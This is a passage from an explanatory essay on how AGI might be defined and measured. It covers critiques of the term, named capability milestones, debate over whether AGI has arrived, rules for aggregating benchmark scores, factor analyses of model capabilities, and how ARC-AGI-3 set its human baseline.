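Because people care about AGI's effects, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone could meaningfully identify an AGI only in retrospect. They expect the economic effects to take decades, as with electricity and computing, because firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves. In assessing danger, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. For example, a model might be able to direct a laboratory's experiments, but it would have that power only if someone put it in charge.

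This argument is persuasive about jobs and growth but weaker about danger, because some harms can happen before a technology is widely adopted. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, a single malicious user could do damage with it while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy it. That user, not society, would then decide how much power to give the model. But the example also supports half of the case, because anyone worried about this in September needed to know how good Astra was at cybersecurity, and a verdict on whether it was an AGI would have added nothing.

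Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI might improve itself in a way that sharply speeds up progress, and they want early warning of it. They point out that AGI and such self-improvement could each occur without the other. So they accept that some capability thresholds are worth watching for, but object to treating AGI as one of them.

### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are less concerned with whether anyone can detect AGI than with what happens to a field that pursues it. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

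| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Luck and incentives select goals that have little merit |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for |
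| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say in the goals |

Generality debt matters most for measurement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can take in and how well it handles data unlike its training data. An evaluator who reports only that a system has become "more general" has avoided choosing among these meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also wary of the ARC tests, which they think became another leaderboard on which companies compete while the press follows the results. The attention Astra's 99.9% received fits that description.

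They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people. They also consider defining AGI better instead, and they grant that Morris and colleagues' levels reduce the illusion of consensus and could bring values into the open. But they argue that people mainly want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the words "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

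The second reply would also count against most substitute terms. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's, but that word raises even greater expectations. If the trouble comes from people's hopes and fears, changing the term will not remove it for long.

### Naming the capability instead

Todd and Toner both recommend replacing "AGI" with a description of the particular ability that one expects to matter. Toner's examples include AI that can sustain itself without human help in producing energy and chips. Todd lists six kinds of AI to watch for:

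1. AI that automates coding, which would earn money for further research and is a step toward automating AI research.
2. AI that automates AI research, which could speed up AI progress.
3. AI that does most economically important remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person.
4. AI that automates scientific research, which could speed up technology in general.
5. AI that automates the production of what it runs on, including chips, solar panels and software.
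6. AI that does most economically important tasks, including physical ones, more efficiently than people.

AI had achieved none of these when Todd wrote the list in spring 2026. Todd suggests making the second more exact by requiring that progress would slow more if the developer stopped using AI than if it fired all the human researchers involved.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) goes further in this direction. The group, which forecasts AI progress, says that it has basically abandoned the term AGI in its work, except as a loose name for a bundle of milestones. Its conditions refer to a system that somebody drops into the world of late 2025:

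| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company could remove all its human coders and go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, using 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | It also chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best, using 1% of the computing power |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
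| AI that dominates top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence | It could do the same jobs with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional |

"Twice" has an exact meaning here. The group converts each researcher's percentile into a number of standard deviations from the median, *s*, and requires that

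*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median))

If the best researcher is 2 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 6 above. In a normal distribution, only about one person in a billion is that far above the median, so the group has to imagine drawing researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths.

Nobody can check such a condition directly. Even the automated coder is hard to verify, because no company will dismiss its programmers as an experiment. The group instead extrapolates METR's time horizons and guesses which horizon would correspond to an automated coder. That guess has become harder to test now that METR's tasks are too easy for the best models.

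Even so, the first milestone is useful in a way that "AGI" is not, because people who disagree completely about whether Astra is an AGI could still accept that, on the evidence from October 2026, OpenAI did not yet have an automated coder. Its agents were still failing at most of their tasks in writing code for running and serving models, and a company that relied on them alone would have slowed down badly.

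Forecasters can change named milestones too. In April 2025 the group's main milestone was a "superhuman coder", which had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. By December it had switched to the less demanding automated coder. But it also used the new model to forecast the old milestone, and got December 2031 instead of 2027 or 2028. Readers could therefore separate the change in the forecast from the change in the definition, which is rarely possible when someone revises a prediction about AGI.

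### Stages without the destination

The AI Futures milestones are effectively a staged indicator, though they aren't called one. They are ordered, each has a stated condition, and a superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder. An AI at the fourth milestone is supposed to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI. The group has therefore kept an end point like AGI and given it a more precise name. However, its test for that milestone covers only remote jobs, which is narrower than the description.

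Todd's list is closer to a profile, because its items don't have to be met in order. AI might automate AI research before it could do most other remote work. Each item is also a pass-or-fail test with a vague boundary. "Most economically important tasks", for example, is open to the same sorites argument as "AGI".

Morris and colleagues' percentile thresholds are largely conventional, whereas Todd and the AI Futures Project choose points at which they expect something to happen, such as faster AI progress. Anyone who doubts the mechanism can therefore dispute the choice. Choosing thresholds this way answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about decisions, though they would still dispute how fast the effects would follow. It also makes the list of milestones depend on a theory of what drives AI progress. As Todd acknowledges, someone who expects progress to come from revenue and computing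 power rather than from AI doing AI research should watch different milestones.

So a person can stop asking when AGI will arrive and still need staged indicators, perhaps more than before. Of the three claims, only the claim that AGI is an incoherent concept would rule out a scale toward it altogether, and that claim is the weakest.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Others would stop asking when AGI will arrive because they think it already has. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued this in a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports,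 they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think people can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

They then remove requirements that no individual person meets. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that on their view general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. The lowest tier of evidence for it is adequate conversation and basic literacy, and the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Leading models meet both. Almost no one reaches the highest tier, revolutionary discovery, so it would be unfair to demand it of a machine. Chen concludes that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

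Some of the replies are about how the models work. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old objection to the Turing test, using the example of an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism of language models, predicting the next piece of text, already explains their behaviour, so nobody needs to infer intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's mechanism could not fully account for what it does. That standard can't be right, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Maudlin's point is sound, but it bears on whether models are intelligent in a deeper sense, not on whether they meet most working definitions of AGI, which concern what a system can do.

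Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that Chen and colleagues mistake high benchmark scores for the flexibility that AGI originally meant. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, the models gave confident verdicts while people tended to withhold judgment. They also play down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems as mainly rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques. This last argument is much weaker now, given what OpenAI's models have since done in mathematics.

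A simpler objection is that the tiers do not test the definition. "Almost all cognitive tasks" includes many easy ones, and both tiers that the models passed leave most of those out. Because AI's abilities are uneven, an olympiad medal is poor evidence that a model could organise a bathroom renovation. A few months after the *Nature* comment, Todd wrote that AI was still worse than almost all humans at some things, including managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, learning from long experience, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat it. Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps, but for Chen and colleagues to be right, the gaps had to be closed by February.

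Their use of clear cases has the same weakness. It works for a human and a calculator because almost any definition counts the human as generally intelligent and the calculator as not. A system that wins olympiads but cannot manage a builder is not a clear case either way. *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities and answers both yes and no to the question in *Nature*'s headline.

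Todd also has a practical reason for resisting the claim that AGI is already here. If people hear this and see that life has hardly changed, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for a system that really can do almost everything a person can.

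## Can separate scores be combined into one verdict?

The argument over whether AGI had arrived by February 2026 was only partly about facts. Chen and colleagues pointed to olympiad medals, and Todd to projects that last more than a couple of days, but each could accept what the other had observed. They disagreed about whether great strength in some abilities can make up for weakness in others. Anyone who combines several scores into one verdict has to answer that question by choosing an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the scores into a single number or decision.

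### Four rules and what they assume

Take again the uneven system that scores 99 for mathematics, 50 for writing and 1 for memory. Four common rules give it very different totals:

| Rule | Calculation for *n* scores | Result for 99, 50 and 1 | What can make up for a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by *n* | 50 | Points gained anywhere else, one for one |
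| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the *n*th root | 17 | Proportional gains, so doubling one score offsets halving another, but nothing offsets a zero |
| Harmonic mean | Divide *n* by the sum of 1 ÷ score | 3 | Very little, because the result can never exceed *n* times the lowest score |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 1 | Nothing |

Each rule suits a different kind of work. If a firm gives the system equal numbers of mathematics, writing and memory jobs, and the scores are its success rates, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs it finishes. If every job needs all three abilities in turn, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, the chance of finishing is the product of the three success rates, and the geometric mean is the cube root of that product. The harmonic mean applies to speeds over equal distances. A cyclist who rides out at 30 km/h and back at 10 km/h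 averages 15 km/h, not the arithmetic mean of 20, because the return takes three times as long. The minimum suits an assembly line, where the slowest station limits output.

A rule for combining scores is partly a claim about how abilities combine in practice, and it can be right for some jobs but not others.

### GPT-5 under each rule

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to Hendrycks and colleagues' use of the arithmetic mean, which can hide a weakness in an essential domain. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every such domain. For instance, poor working memory limits how well people reason, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part.

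Fourati uses a formula that includes all four rules as special cases:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches −∞. Fourati's measure averages M(*p*) over all *p* from −1 to 1, which avoids having to pick a single value.

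This example uses an earlier version of the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5. It differs from the current version only in giving working memory 50% of full marks instead of 40%. The ten percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 50, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, with the zero for long-term memory storage. Their mean is 58%, compared with 57% in the current version.

The second column of the table below shows Fourati's results, except for the minimum. The other two columns show what the same formulas give after one change to the inputs.

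| Rule | GPT-5 | With 1% in place of the zero | With memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 39% | 55% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 24% | 36% | 55% |

The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16% if full marks count as 1, or 10% if they count as 100, as in the paper's main definition. Replacing each zero with 1% of full marks gives 39%. Each tenfold reduction in the constant lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which constant to use. Fourati suggests thinking of the constant as the smallest competence that a test could detect. That is a sensible way to choose it, but it implies a much larger constant, because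 a test with a hundred questions can't detect a competence of one in a million.

The combined measure has the same problem, since the same change of floor moves it from 24% to 36%. Fourati argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things. Within a year the best models were scoring near 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't imply that they were 90% of the way to AGI.

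In the last column, Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5, labeled "GPT-6?", that improves only in memory storage, from 0 to 30. Its arithmetic mean is 3 points higher than GPT-5's, and its geometric mean is more than three times as high. Raising memory storage from 30 to 100 would add only about 7 more points to the geometric mean. It seems right that going from no memory to some memory matters more than going from good to excellent, but the size of the first increase again comes mostly from the floor.

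When a rule penalizes weak scores, the result also depends on the level at which the evaluator applies it. The domain scores are themselves weighted sums of scores for narrower abilities. When Fourati uses geometric means inside the domains too, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, and its auditory processing score falls from 60 to about 1. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too generous. But if the abilities were narrow enough, the same procedure would fail almost everyone, because most people would score zero on at least one. A tone-deaf professor, for example, would score zero for musical judgment.

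### Where the choice of rule matters

The choice of mean makes no difference to the verdict Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which requires 100%. No domain can score above 100%, so any of these means reaches 100% only if every domain does, and strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. Fourati's warning that a system could appear general while failing completely at memory applies to their progress figure, not to their threshold. The arithmetic mean makes a difference when people read 57% as "more than halfway", or when someone proposes to call 90% close enough. Under that mean, a system could score 90% with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory storage.

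The choice of rule can also change which of two real models comes out ahead. Fourati lists 17 benchmark scores from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, including scores for two competitors:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% |

One benchmark accounts for the reversal. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% at understanding screenshots, compared with 36.2% for Claude, and would lead under both rules without that test. A buyer who needs a system to operate office software should care a great deal about this difference, and one who needs help with chemistry could ignore it, but each mean gives both buyers the same ranking.

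### Better than the median person at everything

A verdict can also require a minimum score in every ability. One natural requirement is to beat the human median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, because "better than half of people at everything" sounds like a fair reading of "human-level".

Few people would score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, a person's chance of doing so would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities are correlated, which raises the chance. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11.

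The second figure has a short proof. With correlations of 0.5, each ability score is the sum of a general part *G*, which all ten share, and a separate part, *A*₁ to *A*₁₀, that varies just as much. If scores are measured from the median, an ability is above the median when its separate part is greater than −*G*. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so −*G* and the ten separate parts are eleven independent draws from the same distribution. The person passes if −*G* is the lowest of the eleven. Each draw is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of passing is 1 in 11.

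Nine-tenths of people would therefore fail a test of "human-level" intelligence, even with fairly strong correlations between scores. The rule defines something more demanding than human generality. It can be defended on the grounds that AGI need not resemble any individual, since a system that replaced a varied workforce would have to be decent at everything, whereas a person can choose a suitable job. But a company whose system failed could fairly object that most people would fail too.

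A lower bar fits Legg's phrase "can typically do" better, since someone at the 40th percentile for memory can still remember what people typically remember. But even with a bar at the 10th percentile for each ability, only about 35% of people would pass if abilities were independent, and about 60% if the correlations between them were 0.5.

Measurement error, which Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to estimate for every score, makes strict rules even harsher. If a system is above the median on all ten faculties and each test detects this 95% of the time, the system has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten tests, assuming the errors are independent. Averaging the scores reduces this problem because errors in different directions partly cancel out.

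Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* proposes a stricter rule. A system's score for a family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests for that family, and every family must clear its own threshold. Adding a test can therefore lower a system's level but never raise it. This suits a safety check, where one failure may be enough to cause harm, but in a verdict on AGI it lets anyone who can design an unusually awkward test block a positive result.

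### How large a share counts as most?

The obvious compromise is to require a high standard on most abilities and let a system miss a few. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of people who would be above the median on a given number of abilities is:

| Abilities above the median | If abilities are independent | If every pair is correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1% | 9% |
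| At least nine | 1% | 18% |
| At least eight | 5% | 27% |
| At least six | 38% | 45% |

DeepMind's levels use a rule of this type but don't fix the required share. Morris and colleagues first speak of passing "the majority" of a future benchmark, then say that the required share will probably be very high but not 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent yet still generally intelligent. They hesitate to set a specific figure, such as 90%. In the table, raising the requirement from "more than half" to "all" reduces the share of people who pass from 45% to 9% in the correlated case, and from 38% to 0.1% in the independent one.

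Under a share rule, a small change in scores can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system counted as general if it scored at least 50% in more than half of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. On the earlier scores, GPT-5 reached 50% in six domains and would have qualified. After its working memory score was corrected, it reached 50% in only five and would no longer have qualified, although its arithmetic mean changed by just one point.

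The result also depends on how many tasks the designers assign to each ability. If 5 of 100 tasks test memory across days, a system with no such memory can still pass the other 95 and clear a 90% threshold. If 15 of the 100 test it, the same system can pass at most 85 and misses the threshold. Averages have the same weakness because they depend on the weight the designers give each score.

Requiring both a high share of tasks overall and a modest minimum in every major ability seems more defensible than using either rule alone. A system with no memory would fail the minimum, but one that judges rhythm poorly could still qualify. People would still have to choose both numbers and decide which abilities are major, but they could see exactly what they disagreed about, which they can't see from a single average.

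### One underlying ability, or several?

The choice among these rules would matter much less if models that did well on one test also did well on all the others. The rules would then rank systems in nearly the same order, and a single index would capture nearly all the information in the separate scores.

Researchers check whether separate scores can be combined by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculating how much of the variation a single dimension can reproduce. If models' scores rose and fell in proportion across all the benchmarks, one dimension would reproduce 100% of the variation. With twelve unrelated benchmarks and many models, it would reproduce little more than a twelfth.

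*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used 19 models, all scored on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 and counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a wider collection of scores but had to estimate many that were missing.

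| Study | Data | Variation along the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 onward | About half |

According to Krakauer, the first dimension of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation among people. By this measure, AI models are more uniform than humans. This is compatible with their jaggedness, which means that each model's abilities are uneven by human standards. If all models are very good at algebra and very bad at remembering the previous day, they are jagged in the same way, and the differences between them can still lie along one dimension.

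The number of further dimensions depends on the method. Zhu mentions one earlier analysis that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. Zhu's own analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than almost any that random data of the same shape would produce, and only one factor passes. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to narrow sets of tests.

### Later models are better at everything

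Much of the common dimension may simply reflect when the models were released. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age, but they are only weakly correlated among ten-year-olds. AI models from several years are like the children of mixed ages, because newer models are usually better at everything.

Zhu tested for this by removing from each benchmark the part of the scores that release date could predict. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, since its interval includes zero, and it fell just short of the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) finds a similar problem with size. On a leaderboard of open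 models, the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for the number of parameters in a model. The common factor can still be real, since newer and larger models are more capable, but that doesn't show that one mental ability lies behind all the scores.

Krakauer also analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Models may have begun to specialise, but the last group contains just four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

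Zhu's other test is more informative for practical purposes. Four of the twelve benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu hid each of these in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the best-fitting methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. So a single number is nearly enough to predict a model's score on another benchmark of the kind that leaderboards include. Differences that the number misses can still matter a lot to a particular buyer, as Astra's gains in office work did.

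Epoch AI named its second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it. These models tended to be good at working through tasks with software but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI uses this pattern to compare two explanations of the first dimension. Models might have one deep ability that improves everything at once, or their abilities might be unrelated and rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models equally exceptional at mathematics.

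If there is one deep ability, good results on existing tests are evidence about tasks that nobody has tested, but if developers improve each ability separately, an untested ability could be at any level. Any verdict on AGI therefore depends partly on which is true.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the idea of a single dimension into practice. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this curve:

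expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but *a* is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To rise from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

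The method estimates all three quantities, including the difficulties, together from the scores, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B help to place A and C on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, which Google DeepMind funded, uses this method to compare models from periods too far apart for any one benchmark to cover. Each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near the top or bottom reveals little about how capable the model is.

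The index tracks the pace of progress very well. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. This difference would not have been visible on a saturated benchmark.

The ECI can't easily give a verdict, though. Its scale is relative, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that the scale has no maximum and that a score means nothing by itself. No score corresponds to AGI. The index also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If a model does well on forty benchmarks and terribly on one, the method treats most of the bad result as scatter around the curve, and the model's ECI barely changes.

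### A weakness that every model shares

Factor analysis works on differences between models, so no study that uses it can detect something that all the models lack.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a collection scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and a researcher has to leave the test out of a factor analysis. Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. Suppose every model lost 40 points on one benchmark and the human scores stayed the same. The correlations between benchmarks and the resulting factors would not change, although the models would have become much worse at something people can do.

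The same thing happens in the ECI, where a benchmark that all models do badly on receives a high difficulty rating even if a child could do it. Epoch AI points out that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI on average, not for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues that the usual benchmarks largely measure one thing, and that researchers should add basic cognitive tasks of a different kind.

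A single scale that fits language models may not fit once people are added to the data. Many adults find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models have had the opposite pattern. If a person outscores a model on one test and the model outscores the person on another, no single scale of ability and difficulty can reproduce both results. A common factor among models therefore justifies using one number to compare models with each other, but not to compare them with people, as a verdict on AGI requires.

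### Evidence that could decide between the rules

To find out whether one dimension is enough, researchers would need to give the same questions to many people and many models and record every answer, not just the totals. The models should have been released around the same time, so that differences in release date can't create the correlations. The tests should include tasks that current models do badly, such as learning over several weeks. Researchers could then check whether the same factors describe both people and models. Zhu's and Epoch AI's data don't allow this comparison because they contain only total scores for models.

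A training experiment could distinguish between Epoch AI's two explanations. A developer could improve one ability, such as planning, and see whether unrelated abilities improve without further work. Epoch AI proposes a cheaper test, finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

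Choosing between means requires results on real work. If evaluators had several dozen systems' ability scores and their success rates on long projects, they could estimate which value of *p* in Fourati's formula best predicts success. A value near 1 would mean that strengths make up for weaknesses in that kind of work, and a strongly negative value would mean that the weakest ability sets the limit. The best value would probably differ between types of work, such as translation and running a building project.

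Long-term memory offers the clearest test of which mean is more accurate. If a developer gave a model modest memory storage and changed nothing else, the arithmetic mean would rise slightly, from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise by a very large amount. Evaluators could run the old and new versions on the same month-long projects and see which mean better matched the change in performance.

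## Human level compared with whom, and with which tools?

Most of the scores that an aggregation rule combines are already comparisons with people, so whether a system's memory rates 50 or 80 depends on who else took the test. Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do what people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, list "which people?" among the definition's ambiguities.

Four of the proposals answer the question in four different ways:

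| Proposal | Comparison group | What this does to the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent to Exceptional | Adults who have the skill in question | Raises it for rare skills |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Lowers it for rare skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Leaves it to the pass marks they choose |
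| *ARC-AGI-3* | Members of the public who completed the level | Raises it wherever many people fail |

Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely, but they leave out children and adults who did not finish school. They do so because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain as adults and through formal education. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. Both papers come from Google DeepMind and list Legg as an author, so even one company has not settled on a single comparison group.

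### One translation system, two verdicts

Suppose that 5% of adults speak a certain language, and that a system translates it better than 40% of those speakers. If the system also beats everyone who doesn't speak the language, its rank among all adults is:

95% + (0.40 × 5%) = 97%

Among speakers, the same system is at the 40th percentile, which is below the median, so Morris and colleagues would rate it only Emerging at this task. In a sample like the one Burnell and colleagues propose, it would be at the 97th percentile if 5% of the sample speak the language. The 97th percentile is the relevant figure for a traveller choosing between the system and a random passer-by, while the 40th is more useful to a publisher choosing between the system and a translator.

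Deciding who has the skill also takes judgment. Suppose another 5% of adults know a few phrases, and the evaluator counts them as speakers. The system beats all of them and 40% of the original speakers, so it is now ahead of 70% of the enlarged group and rated Competent, although its translations are the same.

Morris and colleagues switch comparison groups themselves. Their Expert level requires the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people can't draw well, so this is weak evidence about its rank among people who can.

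Comparing systems with either all adults or skilled adults gives odd results if evaluators use the same group for every task. Among all adults, a system could reach the 95th percentile in a language few of them speak by knowing a few hundred words. Among skilled adults, the bar for each task is reasonable, but no one could match the skilled median in a thousand occupations and languages. Few people beat even the general median on ten broad abilities at once. It seems best to compare systems with all adults on things most adults do, such as following a conversation, and with practitioners on specialised work.

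### How ARC Prize set its baseline

ARC-AGI-3 has unusually good human data. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public (its documents give both 458 and 486) at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that staff never mentioned AI testing to them. Each person played for 90 minutes, had one attempt at each game and earned roughly $130 plus $5 for each game solved. Staff asked players to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30.

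About ten people tried each of 414 candidate games, and a game qualified only if at least two of its players finished every level. This rule suits a foundation looking for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, but it also excludes any game that nearly everyone fails and a machine might win.

For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If the number of players is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. It originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but dropped this partly because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest count impossible to achieve. The new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

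People who give up have no action count for the level, so the median leaves them out. In an invented game with one level and ten players, four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and six give up. The median of all ten players would be someone who never finished, but the baseline is 40. A system that takes 40 actions scores 100% and has "matched the human baseline", although it has beaten seven of the ten people and tied with another.

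The average human score in this game is 34%. The first three finishers get 100% each, the maximum for a whole game. The fourth gets (40 ÷ 60)², or 44%, and the other six get nothing.

This effect is strongest on the last levels, which carry the most weight. Only 2 of 14 players finished the public game bp35, so the baseline for its final level is the action count of the slower of the two.

### Where the 48% comes from

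ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, which can be true even if most attempts failed. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a full solution. All ten players solved r11l, but only 2 of 12 solved sp80.

The estimate that the average human tester scored 48% comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders published on 29 July, more than a month before Astra's release. They based it on ARC Prize's gameplay logs but did not show the calculation. From context, it seems to cover the public games, on which OpenAI's settings roughly tripled Sol's score, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol's official score of 7.8% was for private games. An average of 48% is plausible even though only 42% of plays end in a full solution,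 because players also get credit for the levels they complete before giving up.

So about ten people can solve all the games between them, while a typical person scores about half. The previous test, ARC-AGI-2, showed the same pattern. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

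At launch, ARC Prize contrasted "100% human-solvable" games with AI scores below 1%. The human figure counted what a group of people could solve between them, while each AI score was one model's average. The forum user momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get the result it wanted. This is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and the logs that allowed OpenAI to check them. momom2 also describes the test as close to asking whether an AI matches the best human, but the baseline is the median finisher.

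The 48% may understate what people can do. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well within the time limit, and players were paid for each game they solved, which gave them a good reason to leave hard ones. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. ARC-AGI-3 counted plays of more than 30 actions, whereas *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) counted any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds, even if the person then skipped it.

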